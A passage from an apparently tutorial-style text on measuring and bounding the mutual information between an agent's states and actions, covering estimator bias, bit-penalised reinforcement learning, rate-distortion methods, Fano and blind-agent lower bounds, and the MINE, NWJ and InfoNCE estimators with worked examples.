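With 100 states, 4 actions and 1,000 trials, this is 99 × 3 ÷ 1,386 = 0.21 bits, so an agent that ignored the state would appear to use 0.21 bits. If the probabilities were available, the lower estimate from the same 1,000 trials would be off by only about 0.002 bits, because it would require estimating one set of four action frequencies instead of 100 sets.

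Neuroscientists know this bias well. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* simulates neurons that respond to stimuli and shows that the bias shrinks with more trials and grows with more bins. In a simulation in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG and spike train recordings*, the plug-in estimate needed about 100 trials per stimulus for each possible response, and the corrected estimates needed about 3. At those rates, a task with four actions would take about 400 trials per state without a correction and about 12 with one.

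Corrections of this kind cannot help if no state repeats, as with camera images. Each state then has a single recorded action with a frequency of 1, so H(A|S) comes out as zero. The estimated mutual information therefore equals the entropy of the recorded actions, even for an agent that acts at random. Variational estimators, which train a network to detect the dependence between states and actions, are needed for such data.

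### Policy complexity in people and mice

Psychologists call I(S;A) policy complexity and use few enough states to estimate it from counts. Lai and Gershman used the Hutter estimator, which starts with a prior over possible probability tables, updates it with the counts, and averages the mutual information over the result. This reduces the bias from counting, but the estimate depends partly on the prior.

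Lai and Gershman also tested time pressure in their experiment with keys and images. When they cut the time allowed for a response from two seconds to one, policy complexity and reward both fell by about half a standard deviation. One key was correct for two of the three images, and under time pressure participants more often pressed it by mistake for the third. The Blahut-Arimoto policy predicts this increase, since an agent with fewer bits relies more on its overall action frequencies.

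Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, ran four experiments of this type with 468 participants. People used more bits when the pauses between trials were longer, when there were more images to remember, and when a correct answer could pay 2.5 cents instead of 0.025. The effect of the pauses makes sense if people maximise reward per minute, because a slower, more careful response reduces that rate by a smaller proportion when each trial is longer.

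In all four experiments, people earned nearly the best reward possible for the bits they used, but they used fewer bits than would have earned them the most. Liu and colleagues explain this by a mental cost, and the data fit best if that cost rises faster than in proportion to the bits. The evidence for the cost is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour, because they preregistered their behavioural predictions but not the cost models, and incomplete learning might also explain why people used so few bits. Participants also used some bits in the low-pay condition, where a rational participant should have used none, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that people value being right for its own sake.

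Mice also come close to the best possible trade-off. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, five mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. The nine contrast levels served as the states, and with only two actions, policy complexity could be at most 1 bit. Over 55 sessions, the median distance from the optimal curve was 3.1%.

A few sessions lay above the curve, where the true values cannot fall. The paper attributes this to noise in the bit estimates. The estimates also depend on the choice of states. The side with the double reward changed between blocks of trials, but the nine states do not include this, so the estimates do not count bits about the current block.

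The study also found that the mice's dopamine neurons responded less to a reward after a choice with a high value of log p(a|s)/p(a), the quantity whose average is I(S;A). Such choices tended to earn larger rewards (a correlation of 0.53), so the two influences are harder to separate. Still, a statistical model that included both reward size and this log ratio explained the responses better than one without the log ratio.

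### Deterministic policies

Many trained networks, once deployed, always take the highest-scoring action. As with the bumper robot, I(S;A) then equals H(A), so measuring it only requires counting how often the agent takes each action. The leave-one-out upper estimate is less reliable here because it becomes infinite if any sampled state leads to an action that no other sampled state does.

For a deterministic policy, I(S;A) does not show what the agent responds to. If a robot takes four moves equally often, I(S;A) is 2 bits whether it steers by the charger or by one flickering pixel. It is also 2 bits for a robot that circles a block of four squares by repeating a memorised sequence of up, right, down and left, because each square goes with its own move. That robot would make the same moves with its camera covered.

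Whether a policy is random depends on what the state includes. A computer generates its random numbers from a seed, so if the state includes the seed, every policy on that computer is deterministic.

### Sampling temperature

Most networks turn scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(score/T), so a low temperature favours the highest score more strongly. Changing T changes the bits used without changing the network. In the obstacle example, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give odds of 9 to 1 at T = 1. Halving T squares the odds to 81 to 1, and doubling T takes their square root, 3 to 1.

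| Temperature | Probability of the favoured step | I(S;A) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 1 |

A lower temperature does not always give more bits. Suppose the agent steps right with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.6 in the other. At T = 1 it uses 0.09 bits, but near T = 0 it steps right in both states and uses none. The bit count therefore depends on the temperature as well as the network.

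### Continuous actions

A network that sets the angle of a joint typically gives a mean and a standard deviation, which define a normal distribution over angles. The formula for I(S;A) still works, with an integral in place of the sum over actions, and the result is the same in degrees as in radians. If the mean itself varies between states according to a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the network adds noise with standard deviation σ, then

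I(S;A) = ½ log₂ (1 + τ²/σ²)

For τ = 10° and σ = 1°, this is 3.33 bits. Reducing the noise to 0.1° raises it to 6.64 bits, and with no noise it is infinite. The ceiling set by the number of actions no longer applies. For a deterministic controller, the number is meaningful only at a stated precision, such as the motor's.

With a sample of K states, the lower estimate still cannot exceed log K, the limit Poole and colleagues give. Seven independent joints at 3.33 bits each carry 23.3 bits, but the estimate from 10,000 states can be at most 13.3 bits. Reaching 23.3 bits would take more than ten million states.

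The upper bound from a stand-in has no such limit. In this example, a normal distribution that matches the arm's overall spread of angles would be exact. In general, though, nobody knows how far the stand-in is from the true marginal, and we can no longer use the lower estimate to find out.

### Text

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and gives a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of any complete string, so p(a|s) is still available when the action is a long text. But there are too many possible strings to list, so one can estimate the marginal only for the strings the model wrote.

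In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model's reasoning depended on its prompt while they trained the model on puzzles and other tasks. They took the reasoning that the model wrote for each prompt and calculated its probability under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning is much more probable under its own prompt than on average across the batch, it depends on the prompt. Their main experiments used eight prompts per batch, so the estimate for each piece of reasoning can be at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Reasoning can reach that limit by mentioning a few details of its puzzle, and any further information it contains about the puzzle won't raise the estimate.

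They also divide each string's result by its length, so the ceiling is 3 bits divided by the number of tokens, or 0.01 bits per token for a string of 300 tokens. A model at the ceiling whose answers shrank from 300 tokens to 100 would triple its score without depending any more on the prompt. This matters because Wang and colleagues report that reasoning became shorter over training in all eight environments they examined.

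They call all these numbers proxies, partly because the model that scores the strings has to match the one that wrote them. For example, if the model wrote the strings at T = 0.5, scoring them at T = 1 would not give the information used by either policy.

The proxies detected a failure that entropy missed. During training, the model's reasoning stayed varied for any one prompt but became much the same across prompts, and this showed before the success rate fell. Across training runs, one proxy had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while entropy's correlations were slightly negative.

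A correlation of 0.39 leaves many exceptions. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of selecting training examples on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Selecting by length produced the reasoning that was easiest to match to its prompt, with 91% correct matches, but success peaked at only 16%. Another run reached 45% success with 36% correct matches. Reasoning can evidently repeat details of the prompt that do not help solve the puzzle.

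When a model reasons before choosing a move, its move probabilities depend on that particular reasoning as well as the prompt. To estimate p(move|prompt), one has to sample many lines of reasoning and average the resulting move probabilities. The move cannot contain more bits than the whole text, and it may contain far fewer, since thousands of different texts can end in "up".

### Policies with memory and repeated observations

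Suppose a lamp is red or green for a whole episode, with equal probability, and a robot goes left at every step if the lamp is red and right if it is green. Each move carries 1 bit about the lamp. Ten moves together also carry only 1 bit, because the lamp has two possible colours and the first move already reveals which one it is. Adding up the values for the ten steps gives 10 bits, which counts the same bit ten times. That total would be correct if the lamp's colour were chosen independently at random before every step.

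Summing over steps can also give too low a value. Suppose the lamp flashes once, and the robot waits a step and then turns according to the colour it remembers. The current observation gives no information about the current action at either step, because the robot always waits at the first step and the lamp is always dark at the second. The sum is therefore zero, even though the turn depends entirely on the lamp.

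Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, handles both cases. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use a generalised form of it to measure how far an agent's observations can influence what it does. From observations to actions over n steps, the original form is

I(O₁…Oₙ → A₁…Aₙ) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much information all observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions provide. The terms sum to 1 bit for the constant lamp, 10 bits for the changing one and 1 bit for the remembered flash. The sum is zero for the robot that circles the block from a fixed starting point, because its earlier moves determine the next one.

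Ordinary mutual information between the observation and action sequences is unsuitable because it also counts the effect of actions on observations. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between two rooms with different coloured walls and then sees the wall, the colour identifies the chosen room, so the sequences share 1 bit. No observation influenced the choice, so the directed information from observations to actions is zero. Abel and colleagues cite a conservation law under which the mutual information between the two sequences is the sum of the directed information in each direction. Here, the full bit is directed information from actions to observations.

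For a network with memory, the probability of each action given the observations so far and the earlier actions is again available. The method also needs the probability of each action given only the earlier actions. One can train a second network to predict this, and its errors can only raise the expected result, so this again gives an upper bound. The lower estimate is harder to obtain because it requires pairing the actions of one episode with the observations of another, and different actions would have led to different observations. The pairing is valid only if the actions do not affect the observations, or if a simulator can replay the actions from other starting points.

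Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, calculated policies that maximize a quantity of this kind in small worlds. At each step, they measure how much information the new state gives about the new action, given the previous state and action. They acknowledge that this is not quite directed information, because it also conditions on the previous state. They proved that there is always a deterministic policy that reaches the maximum. In a world with two states and two actions, their policy reached 0.92 bits of directed information per step, out of a possible 1.

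In their largest world, the agent could choose between two rooms, neither of which had a reward. In one room every move worked as intended, and in the other every move led to a random square. The agent went to the random room. In the orderly room, the last square and the last move determine the next square, so the new state adds no information.

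## Upper and lower bounds on the bits a task requires

Even when we can't calculate exactly how many bits a task requires, we can often find upper and lower bounds. Any policy that earns the required reward gives an upper bound, as the bumper robot did for the charger task. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, because it must hold for every possible policy, including those nobody has tried.

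An upper bound remains valid if measurement errors only overestimate the bit count or underestimate the reward. Replacing the action marginal with an approximation keeps the bound valid, since it can only raise the expected bit count. The hard part is finding a policy that earns a high reward with few bits.

### Charging an agent for bits

Ordinary training gives an agent no reason to ignore the wallpaper, since ignoring it earns nothing. Researchers can supply a reason by subtracting a charge from the reward at each step:

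β log [p(a|s) / p(a)]

The log ratio averaged over states and actions is I(S;A), so β is the penalty per bit. Suppose an agent next to a hole goes left with probability 0.9, although it goes left only 30% of the time overall. Each such move counts as log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 1.58 bits. If the penalty is one point per bit, the agent loses 1.58 points, which is worthwhile to avoid a hole that would take away 10 points, but not to choose between two equally safe routes.

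MI-SARSA, the algorithm Wu and Sims used for their navigation grids, applies this charge in tasks small enough for a table. The program keeps a value for every action in every state and a running estimate of the action marginal. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts and receives a reward.
2. The program moves the running marginal a small fraction of the way towards the action just taken.
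3. It subtracts the charge from the reward.
4. The agent picks its next action, favouring those with higher values. The program then moves the value of the previous action towards the reduced reward plus the discounted value of the next action.

Wu and Sims trained agents on an 8 × 8 frozen lake with holes and on a 4 × 12 grid beside a cliff. They penalized the agents for the bits they used, with penalties from 0 to 5 and 50 runs at each penalty. Agents used fewer bits and earned less reward when the penalty was higher. They saved bits mainly on open ground. Near the holes, and on the narrow path above the cliff, where a wrong step lost them 100 points, their actions still depended closely on their position.

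Each of these agents provides an upper bound, but probably not the lowest one. MI-SARSA chooses actions at a fixed temperature τ. If the values settle, the update rule implies that the policy is proportional to

p(a)^(β/(β+τ)) × e^(U(s,a)/(β+τ))

where U(s,a) is the reward for the action and everything that follows it. In the Blahut-Arimoto formula, p(a) has an exponent of 1. A MI-SARSA agent therefore leans less on its overall action frequencies than the most economical policy would, unless τ is small compared with β.

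### The same charge for simulated robots

A robot with continuous joint movements has too many states and actions for a table. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, replaced the tables with neural networks. One network is the policy, another models the action marginal, and two more estimate the values of states and of actions. The robot stores each step it takes in a memory. After every step, the program draws a random batch from this memory and adjusts all four networks slightly:

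- The marginal network learns to make the stored actions more probable.
- The value networks learn to predict future reward after the charge.
- The policy network shifts towards actions with a high value and a low charge.

The marginal network turns random noise into a distribution over actions, so estimating an action's probability requires averaging over many noise samples. With few samples, the logarithm of this average is biased low. The estimated number of bits is then too high on average, so it remains an upper bound in expectation.

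Leibfried and Grau-Moya tested the method on simulated robots against soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that in effect compares the policy with a fixed uniform distribution instead of a learned marginal. The method did better on the simpler robots and on a four-legged one called Ant, but not on every complex robot. They suggest that it can limit a robot's performance by favouring actions similar to its past ones.

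The results reported for the robots include the reward they earned but not the number of bits they used. An upper bound for such a robot requires running the finished policy in new episodes and averaging the log ratio over them, with the marginal network held fixed. The log ratios recorded during training can't be used instead, because many of the stored steps come from earlier policies, which visited other states.

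### Paying only for what the agent could not predict

A charge at every step makes an agent pay repeatedly for the same information, as the robot with the constant lamp would. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, avoid this by charging only for what the agent could not predict. An encoder network turns the state into a noisy code, z, and the policy chooses an action from the code alone. Another network, the predictor, forecasts the next code from the current code and action. The charge is

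log [probability of z under the encoder / probability of z under the predictor]

If the predictor's forecast of the code matches the encoder's output, the step incurs no penalty. The program raises the penalty per bit when the agent uses more than a set number of bits and lowers it when the agent uses fewer.

The expected charges, summed over an episode, are an upper bound on the directed information from states to actions. They do not bound the sum of the single-step values of I(S;A), which can be much larger. For example, when a robot walks in a steady rhythm, each action depends strongly on the current position of its legs, but the predictor can forecast most of that position.

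Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, and it reached a total reward of 3,562. A version with a memory network but no predictor reached 1,978, and methods that compare each code with a fixed normal distribution reached about 530. Part of the difference comes from how bits are counted. A fixed distribution makes no allowance for predictable codes, so the same behaviour can count as more bits. Eysenbach and colleagues give the budget in bits, but one of their proofs uses natural logarithms. If their program does too, the budget was 0.43 bits.

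The agents also changed their behaviour to save bits. The walker took longer strides because it needed many more bits whenever a foot touched the ground. In a driving simulation, the agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and agents with a small bit budget stayed more than 30 metres behind. A method that fixed the agent's route in advance would miss these savings and give a higher upper bound.

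### Borrowing estimators from data compression

Engineers who compress images face the same minimisation problem and have developed several neural methods for sources where the exact algorithm fails, as it did on the MNIST handwritten digits.

Lei and colleagues call theirs NERD, for neural estimator of the rate-distortion function. It starts from the expression for the minimum score of a single decision, in which the only unknown is the marginal distribution of the outputs. A network called a generator represents this distribution by turning random noise into outputs. In each round of training, the program

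1. draws a batch of images and generates a batch of outputs,
2. calculates the loss for every pair of image and output,
3. averages e^(−β × loss) over the outputs for each image, takes the logarithm, and averages over the images, and
4. adjusts the generator to make this average larger, which lowers the score.

Any generator's true score is an upper bound on the minimum, for the same reason that any stand-in marginal overestimates the bits. On a source of 20 related, normally distributed numbers, for which theory gives the exact curve, NERD was accurate below 10 bits but unreliable above that, because it needs about 2ᴿ generated outputs to estimate a rate of R bits.

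NERD does not train a separate network for the conditional distribution, which for an agent is the policy. An energy-based method from Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Rate-Distortion Functions Using the Energy-Based Model*, obtains both distributions from one network. The network assigns each output y a number E(y), called its energy, and the two distributions are

marginal: proportional to e^(−E(y))
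conditional: proportional to e^(−E(y) − β × loss)

The program draws outputs from both distributions by taking many small, partly random steps towards lower energy. It then lowers the energy of the outputs from the conditional distribution and raises the energy of those from the marginal. The network stops changing when the two sets balance. This training replaces the second Blahut-Arimoto update. In tests on normally distributed sources, this method and NERD matched the exact curve in 2 and 5 dimensions. In 10 dimensions, both were inaccurate at high rates.

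Variational methods work much like the robot with the encoder. One network turns the picture into a noisy code, and another turns the code into a copy. Comparing the code with a fixed distribution gives the bit count, which is again an upper bound. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, a variational method stayed accurate at high rates on a 5-dimensional normal source, where NERD drifted from the exact curve. The test favoured the variational method because it assumed normal distributions, and the best copies of a normal source are themselves normally distributed.

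The survey also covers methods that estimate mutual information with a critic, a network that scores whether two samples belong together. These methods are less suitable for upper bounds because a critic that has not learned enough gives an estimate that is too low. A search for a policy with a low estimate may then find one whose mutual information the critic underestimates.

### From image loss to reward

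Four things change when the output is an action:

- **The loss becomes missed reward.** The factor e^(−β × loss) becomes e^(βU(s,a)), as in the Blahut-Arimoto updates. With a few discrete actions, no generator is necessary, because a short list of probabilities can represent the marginal.
- **The program needs a reward for every pair.** Anyone can calculate the difference between two pictures, but rewards for untried actions are as hard to obtain here as for the exact algorithm.
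- **The reward must be differentiable.** NERD and the energy-based method improve their outputs by following the slope of the loss. A reward of 1 for catching a ball and 0 for missing it has no useful slope, so a smooth value network has to replace it during training.
- **The agent may not see the whole state.** Information theorists call this the indirect rate-distortion problem. The solution is to replace the loss with its average over all the states that could lie behind an observation. Wu and colleagues describe a method that learns this average by regression from examples, much as agents learn the value of an action after an observation. The result is a bound on I(O;A), and therefore also on I(S;A).

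None of these changes handles tasks with several steps, and errors in a learned reward remain a problem. Running the resulting policy in the real task, measuring its actual reward, and counting its bits against a fixed stand-in still gives a valid bound. This bound holds however badly the estimator worked, although a bad estimator will usually make it high.

### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality gives the simplest lower bound. Suppose a robot has to fetch a part that is equally likely to be in any of 16 drawers, and it opens the right drawer 90% of the time. The state is the number of the drawer that holds the part.

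Now imagine someone who sees only which drawer the robot opens and tries to work out where the part is. Learning whether the robot was right would give this person at most H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. If the robot was right, nothing remains uncertain. If it was wrong, which happens 10% of the time, 15 drawers remain, and telling them apart takes at most log₂ 15 = 3.907 bits. So

H(S|A) ≤ 0.469 + 0.1 × 3.907 = 0.860 bits
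I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A) ≥ 4 − 0.860 = 3.14 bits

No robot can achieve 90% success with fewer than 3.14 bits, whatever its sensors or software. A robot that opens the right drawer with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random, uses exactly that many.

The argument requires each state to have a different correct action. On the nine squares with the charger, moving right is correct from six of the eight starting squares, so knowing that the robot made a correct move still leaves several possible starting squares.

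### Comparing an agent with a blind one

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, remove this restriction by comparing the agent with a blind one. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Let R₀ be the highest average reward that an agent can earn without any observation. They prove that a sensor with few bits about the state cannot raise the reward far above R₀, and they use this to calculate a reward ceiling for a given sensor. With the action in place of the observation, the same argument shows how many bits a policy with average reward R must use:

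I(S;A) ≥ R log₂(R/R₀) + (1 − R) log₂[(1 − R)/(1 − R₀)]

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities R and R₀. The bound can be derived by recording many state-action pairs from an agent, then shuffling the actions so that each is paired with a random state. The KL divergence between the original and shuffled pairs is I(S;A). For each pair, we toss a coin whose probability of heads equals the pair's reward. The original pairs give heads with probability R, and the shuffled pairs with probability at most R₀, because shuffled actions don't depend on the state. Processing data cannot increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the coin tosses is at most I(S;A).

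For the drawers, R₀ is 1/16, and the formula again gives 3.14 bits. For the charger, a blind robot that always goes right earns the reward on six squares out of eight, so R₀ = 0.75. A perfect policy therefore uses at least log₂(1 ÷ 0.75) = 0.415 bits, and the exact requirement is 0.5 bits.

The bound can also be far too low. In the world with state probabilities of ¾ and ¼, a success rate of 88.1% requires 0.284 bits, but the formula gives only 0.077. The formula gives the same value for every task with the same R and R₀, so it cannot exceed the number of bits that the least demanding of those tasks requires. One undemanding task has four equally likely states and four actions, and each action fails in exactly one state. A blind agent also succeeds 75% of the time there, but 88.1% success requires only 0.077 bits.

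### Tasks with several steps

For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last decision. For every sequence of earlier actions, they calculate the reward of the best next action chosen without the sensor, add the upper bound already calculated for the remaining steps, and raise the total by as much as the sensor's information allows. This gives an upper bound on reward for the whole task that holds even for policies that remember every observation.

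Majumdar and colleagues first tested the ceiling using a row of five squares. The third is the goal, the fifth is lava, and the robot starts at random on any square except the lava. In each of five steps it earns 1 point at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere, and it cannot leave either the goal or the lava. A blind robot does well by going left, right and right, which leads to the goal from every starting square and earns 3.425 points on average. The calculated ceiling for a sensor that gives no information was 3.5. For better sensors, the ceiling followed the exact optimum fairly closely. Calculating the ceiling took 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for the exact solution.

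Replacing KL divergence with other measures of distance between distributions could lower the ceiling further. Those measures do not count bits, so only the KL version bounds I(S;A).

The lava task is small enough to count the required bits by hand. A robot with perfect sight can earn 4.1 points on average. To do so, it has to go right from the first two squares and left from the fourth, while either move is harmless at the goal. Going right from the goal two thirds of the time minimizes the information that the first move carries about the starting square, at 0.69 bits. After that, the robot can go right every time without looking, so the best return requires 0.69 bits for the whole episode.

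To apply the blind-agent formula, we can treat the five moves as a single action and divide the points by 5. This gives R = 0.82, R₀ = 0.685 and a lower bound of 0.07 bits. The score can instead measure how much the robot loses compared with the best play from its own starting square. The largest possible loss is 4 points, and the best blind robot loses 0.675 on average. On this scale R = 1 and R₀ = 0.83, and the bound rises to 0.27 bits. Since rescaling the score changes the bound without changing the task, trying several scales can give a tighter bound.

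### Two tasks with continuous sensors

In another task, a robot moves along the ground to stay under a falling ball, choosing among nine speeds at each of five steps. The ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so policies that don't use a sensor do poorly. Majumdar and colleagues found that an ordinary controller with a noise-free sensor achieved a higher reward than the upper bound for any controller using a sensor with their standard noise level, which proves that no software can make up for that much noise.

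The third task is the closest to a real robotics problem. A robot faces six randomly placed pillars, measures distances along several rays, and chooses one of ten paths. Its reward is the probability of avoiding a collision. At 95% confidence, no policy with five rays can exceed a reward of 0.79. A neural network with 50 rays reached about 0.86, so the denser sensor is provably better for this task.

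The network achieves a success rate of 0.86 using at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, because it always takes the path it rates highest out of ten. A lower bound requires the success rate of the best fixed path. If this were 0.6, the formula would give 0.23 bits. A simulator that places pillars at random and checks each path is enough to estimate this rate. With 20,000 random layouts, all ten estimates are within about 0.012 of the truth at 95% confidence. A valid lower bound must use the top of this range for the blind reward and the bottom of the corresponding range for the network's reward.

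To compute the ceilings, Majumdar and colleagues also have to calculate how probable each sensor reading is in each state, which is possible for a simulated distance sensor but not for a camera in a kitchen. If their sensor model is wrong, the ceiling will be wrong too. They need a finite list of actions and have to go through every sequence of them. Nine speeds over five steps make 59,049 sequences, and over 20 steps they would make about 10¹⁹.

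Applying the shuffling argument to whole episodes avoids the need for a sensor model. The comparison is then with the best blind agent in the same environment, and the result is a lower bound on the directed information from states to actions. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a weaker form of this, showing that a policy with C nats per episode loses at most √(C/2) of the maximum return when it has to act on its predictions alone. A large loss without observations therefore means that the policy was using information. Their inequality cannot give a lower bound above 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per episode. The coin formula can give a higher one, but not above log₂(1/R₀).

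### Entropy that only observation can remove

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a lower bound in 2000 that does not mention reward. Many tasks consist of making an uncertain situation more certain, such as bringing a ball to rest at a known place from wherever it happens to be. Let ΔH be the reduction in the entropy of the state that an agent achieves with one action, and ΔH₀ the largest reduction that any fixed action can achieve from any starting distribution. Their inequality is usually written as a limit on control, ΔH ≤ ΔH₀ + I(S;A). Rearranged, it becomes

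I(S;A) ≥ ΔH − ΔH₀

The proof takes two steps. First, knowing which action the agent took reduces the uncertainty about the initial state by I(S;A) on average. Second, among cases with the same action, the agent acted like a blind one, so the action itself can remove at most ΔH₀ more.

Suppose an arm pushes a puck towards a mark. The puck's initial position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 cm, and each action shifts the puck by some distance. A fixed shift moves the whole distribution without narrowing it, so ΔH₀ = 0. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 cm therefore takes at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The rate-distortion function of a normal source also gives 3 bits, so the bound is exact. The calculation holds even though positions and actions are continuous.

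In the lava task, the inequality gives no useful lower bound. Moving left, right and right takes the robot from any of four equally likely squares to the same square, which removes 2 bits of entropy without any observation. A lower bound of this kind therefore depends on the dynamics as well as the goal.

The inequality is more useful for tasks in which errors grow. If the error in balancing a pole doubles at every step, its entropy rises by 1 bit per step, and an agent must use at least 1 bit per step to keep the error from spreading. Control engineers call this result the data-rate theorem. The total bound grows with the length of the task, whereas the comparison with a blind agent gives at most log₂(1/R₀) bits for a whole episode.

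### How close the two sides come

The examples in this section give the following bounds:

| Task and result | Lower bound, bits | Fewest bits achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 16 drawers, 90% success | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Puck, standard deviation reduced to 1 cm | 3 | 3 |
| Charger, perfect policy | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Lava, best return | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| States with probabilities ¾ and ¼, 88.1% success | 0.08 | 0.28 |

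The upper and lower bounds are equal when the task is symmetric or all the variables are normally distributed. In the last three rows, the upper bound is exactly the number of bits required, so the gap is entirely due to the lower bound being too low. The stopping guarantee of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gives a tighter lower bound for small tables. With sampled states, it also gives one for single decisions among a few actions whose values are all known.

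A small gap in reward can correspond to a large gap in bits. Majumdar and colleagues compare rewards, and in several cases their upper bounds are close to the rewards of the best policies. But in the cell colony, the last percentage point of success accounted for most of the bits, so an upper bound on reward that is off by one point could leave most of the required bits undetermined.

Neural methods have not closed the gap between upper and lower bounds for images. Lei and colleagues compared NERD on MNIST with an earlier method that trains one network for an upper bound and another for a lower bound. The two upper bounds agreed on parts of the rate-distortion curve, but the lower bound stayed below them and its training was unstable. A finite sample also limits how high a rate the lower bound can establish.

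The gap is widest for long tasks with complicated dynamics. At 0.3 bits per observation, the two-legged walker uses up to 300 bits in an episode of 1,000 steps, the standard limit for that robot. Even if the best blind policy earned only 1% of the maximum return, comparing the walker with it could not prove a requirement above log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits per episode. The improvement from 1,978 to 3,562 points on the same budget suggests that better training could reduce the 300 bits. Raising the lower bound with the entropy inequality would require knowing how much any fixed action can narrow the distribution of the walker's positions and speeds. A foot landing on the ground can narrow it considerably, because many different leg speeds all become zero.

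## Variational estimators of mutual information and their proven limits

The methods described so far need the agent's action probabilities, states that repeat often enough to count, or a reward for every action. A recording of a human driver has none of these, only camera images that never repeat and the steering movement that followed each one. With such data, researchers train a neural network to recognise which actions go with which states, and use its success to estimate I(S;A).

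### True pairs and shuffled pairs

The program starts with recorded state-action pairs and makes a second set by shuffling the actions. As in the comparison with a blind agent, the KL divergence between the distributions of the recorded and shuffled pairs is I(S;A).

A critic network reads a pair and returns a score, T(s,a), which should be high for true pairs. The ideal score is

T(s,a) = ln [p(a|s) / p(a)]

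This is the logarithm of how many times more common the pair is among the true pairs than among the shuffled ones. The earlier agent that meets an obstacle on its left or right steps away from it with probability 0.9. Steps away make up 90% of the true pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, a ratio of 1.8. For steps towards the obstacle the ratio is 0.2. The average logarithm over the true pairs gives the same mutual information as before:

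0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits

Nobody knows the ideal scores for camera images, so the critic has to learn them. The estimators average the critic's scores over the true pairs and subtract a term that grows when shuffled pairs score highly. Without that term, a critic could inflate the estimate by giving every pair a score of 100.

### Three formulas

Three estimators are in wide use. MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, comes from Belghazi and colleagues (2018) and rests on a formula by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. NWJ takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2010). Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE in 2018. In nats, the formulas are

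MINE = E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

NWJ = E_true[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

InfoNCE = average over i of ln [ e^T(sᵢ,aᵢ) / mean over j of e^T(sᵢ,aⱼ) ]

where i and j run over the K pairs in a batch. Training adjusts the critic to make the value as large as possible.

For any critic, the exact value of these formulas is at most the true information. For MINE, reweighting the shuffled pairs in proportion to e^T gives a new distribution q. The formula equals I(S;A) minus the KL divergence from the true pairs to q, and a KL divergence is never negative. NWJ is never higher than MINE for the same critic, because ln x is never more than x/e. The best critic for NWJ is the ideal score plus 1.

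Suppose a crude critic gives the obstacle agent a score of ln 3 for a step away and 0 for a step towards the obstacle. Then

MINE = 0.9 ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.296 nats = 0.43 bits
NWJ = 0.9 ln 3 − 2/e = 0.253 nats = 0.36 bits

Both are below the true 0.53 bits. A better critic would close the gap.

These guarantees weaken with a finite recording. A large network can memorise the true pairs it trained on and score them too highly, so the final estimate should use new pairs. Even with new pairs, MINE estimates tend to be too high, because MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, and that logarithm is biased low. Poole and colleagues point out that a MINE estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. NWJ takes no such logarithm, so with a fixed critic and new pairs its expected value is a lower bound.

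### An InfoNCE batch by hand

In InfoNCE, the critic scores each state with all K actions in the batch, so the actions from the other pairs serve as the shuffled ones. Here is a batch of four images from a driving recording, with invented values of e^T. Action i is what the driver did at image i.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Row average | Own value ÷ average | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
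| Image 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.415 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Image 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.585 |

The mean of the last column, 1 bit, is the estimate from this batch. For image 4, the critic scores action 2 higher than the driver's actual action, perhaps because both are gentle right turns, so this image adds little to the estimate.

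The estimate from four pairs can never exceed 2 bits. Each image's own value is included in its row average, so even if the other three values shrink to zero, the average is still a quarter of the image's own value and the ratio is 4. With K pairs, the ratio is at most K and the estimate is at most log₂ K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Identifying the correct match among 128 candidates every time demonstrates only 7 bits of information. Averaging over more batches makes the estimate steadier but does not raise this limit.

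The ceiling also affects estimates below it. Suppose an agent has M equally likely actions and the state determines which one it takes, so that the true information is log₂ M. Even with an ideal critic, InfoNCE gives the following averages for K = 128:

| True information, bits | InfoNCE on average, bits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 3.91 |
| 7 | 6.18 |
| 10 | 6.88 |
| 20 | 7.00 |

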